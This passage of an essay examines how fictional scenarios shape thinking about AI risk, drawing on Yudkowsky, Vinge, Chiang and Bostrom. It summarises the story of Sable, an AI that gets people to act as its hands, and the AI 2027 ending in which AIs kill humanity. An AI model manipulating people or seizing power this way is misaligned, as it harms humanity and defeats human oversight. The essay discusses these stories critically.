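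Yudkowsky's deeper objection is to starting the discussion from a film's scenario. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, and he supposes that a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* would take a hundred. Somebody who begins by asking whether AIs will keep us in capsules has accepted the scriptwriters' answers to about 98 of them and argues only about the last two. Scriptwriters also choose scenarios that are fun to watch. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity went extinct without warning and without anything to replace it.

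Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake over one of Vinge's characters. Someone had remarked that Vinge didn't seem to expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much more intelligent, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that Tunç had never had any hardware, because Vinge had made him up. At most, the character was weak evidence of what Vinge expected, and Vinge might have made him less powerful just to help the plot.

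Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on Sable's story, and they invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story of their own. This is consistent with the rule in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay. But they also say that some people feel the danger is much more real once they have vividly imagined one path to ruin. Yudkowsky worried about this effect in 2007, when he asked how much damage a two-hour film could do to a person's judgement.

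The story of Sable, which gets people to act as its hands, can legitimately change the mind of a reader who thought a computer without hands could do no harm. The reader has learned an argument that could have been stated in a single sentence. If the reader also comes to think humanity will probably end this way, the extra confidence has come from the storytelling.

### An end to human stories?

Chiang writes in Lit Hub that superintelligence, as a fictional idea, limits the kinds of stories an author can tell, but that once people imagine it as something that could really exist, "it becomes an end to human narratives altogether". He is describing how people in Silicon Valley talk about the singularity, in a tone he finds eschatological, like talk of the Last Judgement. He doubts that computers will improve themselves into superintelligence, so his remark is better read as a criticism of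 that talk than as a forecast.

Human stories would end if superhuman minds wiped people out, but they might continue if people survived. Medieval peasants had little influence over their kings, but they still fell in love and quarrelled with their brothers. Banks set a series of novels among people whose computers could run everything without them.

Vinge thought that even the best outcome would be hard to recognise as ours. A mind that never grew couldn't live forever, he wrote, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a repeating loop of tape than a person. If it did grow, it might eventually feel little in common with the human it had once been. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume that minds stay separate.

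In the ending where the AIs kill everyone, *AI 2027* continues the story a little way past human extinction. The AIs breed creatures that resemble people about as much as corgis resemble wolves. These creatures sit all day in something like an office, looking at reports of what the AIs are doing and enthusiastically approving of everything.
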